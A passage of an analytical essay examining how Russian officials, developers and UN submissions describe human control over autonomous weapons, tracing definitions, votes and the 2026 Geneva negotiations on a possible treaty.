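| April 2020 | Davydov, foundation | Future | People set tasks and control actions |
| May 2021 | Shoigu, defence minister | Supposedly existing | The machine |
| 2025 | Breshenkov and Nechayev, National Guard | Future | The machine |

Which institution people worked for explains little about what they said. Four senior figures at the foundation gave four different accounts within five years, and the defence ministry included both the institute that wanted robots to use weapons independently and the spokesman who described remote control.

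The date of a statement does not explain much either, at least before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Rogozin announced a system that would strike by itself two years before he warned about nuclear machines, and the press reported the research institute's proposal in the same year that Dul'nev and Korablin described the human monopoly on opening fire. The impatience of 2025 may be a real change, but it comes from researchers' articles, which are hard to compare with ministers' earlier remarks.

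What officials and developers said depended partly on their audience. Kalashnikov was advertising, and Shoigu was entertaining the public with talk of science fiction. But Shoigu was also at a public forum when he described remote control in 2018.

Whether the robot already existed is a better guide to what people said. They usually mentioned the operator when describing an existing robot, but often left him out when describing a future one. This would make sense if many of them thought human control was needed because of the limits of current technology. Marcinek and Han likewise thought that Russian leaders might endorse full autonomy if it became feasible.

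Davydov stands out slightly because he kept a person in control even when talking about the future. However, Grigoriev had done the same in 2016, and Putin's 2006 remark was at least as categorical. Neither of them said human control would "always" be required, but that word comes from Nadibaidze's paraphrase of Davydov.

Even Davydov may have been less cautious in his interview than the paraphrase suggests. Thomas cites the interview for the statement that Marker's designers intended the robot to be fully autonomous, with the operator only designating the target.

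## What is Russia's official position, and does it require as much human control?

Russia's official position requires no more human control than Davydov did, and probably a little less. In its papers to the United Nations, Russia accepts that people must keep control of autonomous weapons. But it wants each state to choose the form of control, and it does not require anyone to approve an attack. It opposes both a ban and a new binding treaty.

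Russia submitted its papers from 2017 to 2021 to the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. The group meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. It decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. Russia submitted its 2024, 2025 and 2026 papers to wider UN discussions, but reused much of the earlier wording.

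### What Russia counts as an autonomous weapon

When the expert group first met, in November 2017, Russia argued that there was nothing yet to regulate. In a paper quoted in Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations* (2017), Russia called "the lack of working samples of such weapons systems" the main problem in the discussion. It also warned that limits on weapons could hold back peaceful research, because civilian and military machines use the same technology.

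Paul Scharre of CNAS found this incongruous, because Russian companies seemed to be racing to build weapons that Russia said did not exist. Kalashnikov had announced its self-aiming gun module four months earlier. Bendett was more charitable and told Defense One that the Russians were unsure how AI-driven robots would work in battle.

In April 2018, Russia gave the group its defence ministry's working definitions in *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (Russian Federation, 2018). The ministry defines an "autonomous weapons system" as any uncrewed machine, other than a munition, that performs military tasks by remote control, autonomously or both. This definition includes Nerekhta, even though its gun was fired by remote control.

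Russia wanted a much narrower definition for the talks. In its 2019 paper, it proposed discussing only uncrewed machines, "other than ordnance", that carry out missions "without any involvement of the operator". It repeated this definition in 2024.

This leaves out any weapon that an operator steers, fires or has to approve. It also leaves out ordnance, which arguably includes loitering munitions such as the Kargu-2 and the exploding drones that Davydov wanted Marker to carry. Russia asked the group to leave out uncrewed aircraft as well, arguing that they are merely highly automated. Together, these exclusions cover most of the weapons that worry other governments.

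In the 2018 paper, Russia also argued that existing military systems with a high degree of autonomy do not belong in the category, and that the group could discuss only what future weapons with "advanced" AI might be like. Russia considers rules premature until such a weapon exists, but an army that has one can describe it as an existing automated system, which Russia also wants to keep out of the talks.

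Russia's reason was that the definition many governments favor would cover systems already in service. That definition is based on two functions, identifying a target and giving the command to hit it, and Russia said some existing systems do both better than people. That is true of the naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles. But a definition only determines which weapons governments discuss, and they could include such guns and then permit them. Governments also don't have to wait for working samples. Under the same convention, they banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle.

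### What Russia counts as human control

The closest Russia's papers come to a rule is a statement, first made in the 2019 text, that the control system of an autonomous weapon should allow "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to intervene and change how the weapon operates or switch it off. A person planning the operation initially decides whether and how to use the weapon.

This requires less human control than it seems to. A weapon can allow intervention without anyone being required to watch it, and the "upper-level control system" could be either another machine or a headquarters staffed by officers, since the Russian phrase covers both. The Russian text uses *kontrol'*, or checking, for human control and *upravlenie*, or steering, for the system that runs the weapon. Russia was thus asking for human oversight of the machine but left open how it would be run.

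Russia sounded firmer in *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (Russian Federation, 2021), where it committed itself to human control over these weapons "no matter how 'advanced'" they become. But it let each state decide what form that control takes, and said direct operation was not the only way to ensure it.

The other ways appear in the Russian Federation's 2024 paper, which lists eight:

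- making the weapon more reliable
- limiting the types of target
- limiting the duration, area and scale of use
- intervening in time and switching the weapon off
- testing it in real conditions
- letting only trained people manage it
- checking its production
- checking its disposal

Only timely intervention clearly gives a person something to do once an attack has begun. Limiting targets, time and area is task-setting, and most people would describe the checks on production as quality control. Elsewhere in the paper, Russia mentions continuous monitoring by an operator who can end the mission, which would be supervision with a veto. But it lists this among several measures that "could be effective", so a state may do without it.

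Russia took the idea of indirect control furthest in 2018, when it argued that a machine that identifies and hits a target is still carrying out human instructions, because people set those functions through algorithms. If programming counts as control, every weapon would be under human control, and a promise to maintain that control would not rule out any weapon.

Many other governments want "meaningful human control", meaning that a person understands the situation well enough to make a real decision about the use of force. Russia rejects the phrase as political and unrelated to law. In 2018 it doubted that anyone could work out criteria for how significant a person's control has to be. In its 2025 paper, it also rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The expert group proposed very similar wording in its draft, Reuters reported in ThePrint in March 2026.

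Russia is more definite about responsibility. It says the official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use is responsible for that use and must know how the weapon works. It holds developers and manufacturers responsible for their own decisions.

In its latest paper, written in June 2026, Russia lists intervention and deactivation only among "possible methods" of control and omits the separate requirement that every weapon allow them. Russia probably shortened the text rather than changed its policy, because it refers readers to the 2025 paper for its principles, and that paper includes the requirement.

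### The armed forces' own concept

In the 2025 paper, Russia also told the UN that in 2022 it had adopted a concept for how its armed forces develop and use weapons with AI. Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako describes the concept in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) as internal guidelines for human accountability. Neither account quotes a rule about who may open fire. An officer can be accountable for a mission in which the robot chose every target, so the concept is not evidence that Russian troops must approve each attack.

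Russia added that its legislation "fully provides for" the guiding principles on such weapons that the convention's members approved in 2019. Yet in the same year, three years after the concept, Breshenkov and Nechayev of the National Guard were still asking for a law specifying who is responsible. If they were right that no such law existed, Russian law had not settled who is responsible, although Russia says existing rules do.

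### Votes and negotiations, 2023 to 2026

Russia voted against the UN General Assembly's resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons in both 2023 and 2024. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 161 states in favour of the 2024 resolution. Explaining its vote on 6 November 2024, Russia objected mainly that the sponsors wanted to open a parallel discussion in New York and so undermine the expert group. It also complained that the text dwelt on the dangers of these weapons, ignored their advantages, and gave human rights and ethics too large a role. It opposed "artificial" bans and deadlines.

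In 2025, 156 states supported a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The resolution called on the convention's members to finish the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiation".

Russia has a clear reason to prefer Geneva, where it has a veto, to the General Assembly, which votes by majority. Russia says it prefers Geneva because the expert group there includes the states that develop such weapons. A treaty without those states would indeed restrain few of the weapons.

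The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chairman told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations record. The report contains elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", meaning governments had not decided whether the agreement would be binding.

They were supposed to discuss that at the convention's review conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the US and Russia looked set to resist binding rules. A dispute over observers' rights stalled the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

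Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a set of rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. A clear majority at first backed talks on a binding protocol (an additional treaty under the convention), to be finished by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

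Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and part of his account comes from closed meetings. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that nations agreed to take two more years to "elaborate" a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, still called this a "significant achievement". Russia conceded little, since any agreement will again need its consent.

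### Russia's case and its critics

Russia argues first that existing humanitarian law is enough. Commanders must already distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Russia pointed out in June 2026 that these duties apply to people, not machines, so a new machine does not remove them. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined it to check whether a new weapon would be lawful.

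Outsiders cannot tell how well such checks work. Russia stresses that Article 36 does not require states to use a particular method or publish their findings, and it considers a common international procedure unnecessary.

Timing is a harder problem. Suppose an officer orders a robot to guard a bridge overnight, and at 4 a.m. it fires on a farmer's tractor. Under Russia's papers, the officer is responsible, but he made his decision before the tractor arrived, and whether an attack is lawful depends on who is there when it happens. Russia could reply that he should have set tighter limits on the area, hours and kinds of target. Such limits would work well at a closed military site but much less well in a village.

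Russia's second argument is that automation may reduce errors. Machines do not get tired or frightened, and Russia expects them to aim more accurately and hit fewer civilians by accident. In 2018 it cited the advantage of guided bombs over unguided ones, but that example supports better guidance, not letting the weapon choose the target. In 2024 it also listed an operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the sources of harm that automation could reduce. Those attitudes may lead a soldier to refuse unlawful orders as well as lawful ones.

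Mako's answer comes from the war in Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 percent more casualties than the year before. Operators control some Russian drones through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed, so they can call off an attack until the last moment. Russian forces have used such drones to hunt civilians. This is strong evidence that human control does not guarantee lawful use, but weaker evidence against automation, because people chose those targets.

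It is less certain whether any Russian weapon in Ukraine already chooses its own targets. According to the Lieber Institute article, machine vision helps Russian drones navigate and recognise targets, while a human commander makes the final decision to attack. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflict zones, but its report does not name the weapons or the armies. A camera and a processor in a drone's wreckage show that it could have recognised a target, but not that it chose one, since an operator may have selected the target before the radio link failed.

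### Davydov's words and the state's

| Point | Davydov, April 2020 | Russia's UN papers, 2018–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | People, unspecified | The official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use |
| When? | When setting the task, and apparently during the mission | Before the mission, with a possibility of intervening later |
| Does it bind anyone? | No | Only through existing law; each state chooses its form of control |
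| What exceptions? | None stated | None to human control, but the proposed definition leaves out ordnance, drones and existing systems |

In both Davydov's condition and the paper Russia had submitted 13 months earlier, a person sets the mission and people keep some control over the machine afterwards. There is no evidence that he had the paper in mind, but the similarity makes it more plausible that he meant oversight rather than approval of each shot.

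Davydov wanted people to control the robots' actions, which suggests that someone is exercising control during the mission. The Russian state asks only that a person or a higher system be able to intervene. On this point, Davydov asked for slightly more than his government did, though this difference depends on Nadibaidze's paraphrase.

The state goes further than Davydov did on responsibility, because it names the official who must answer for the weapon's use. Neither Davydov nor the state requires a robot to hold its fire when it loses contact with its operator.
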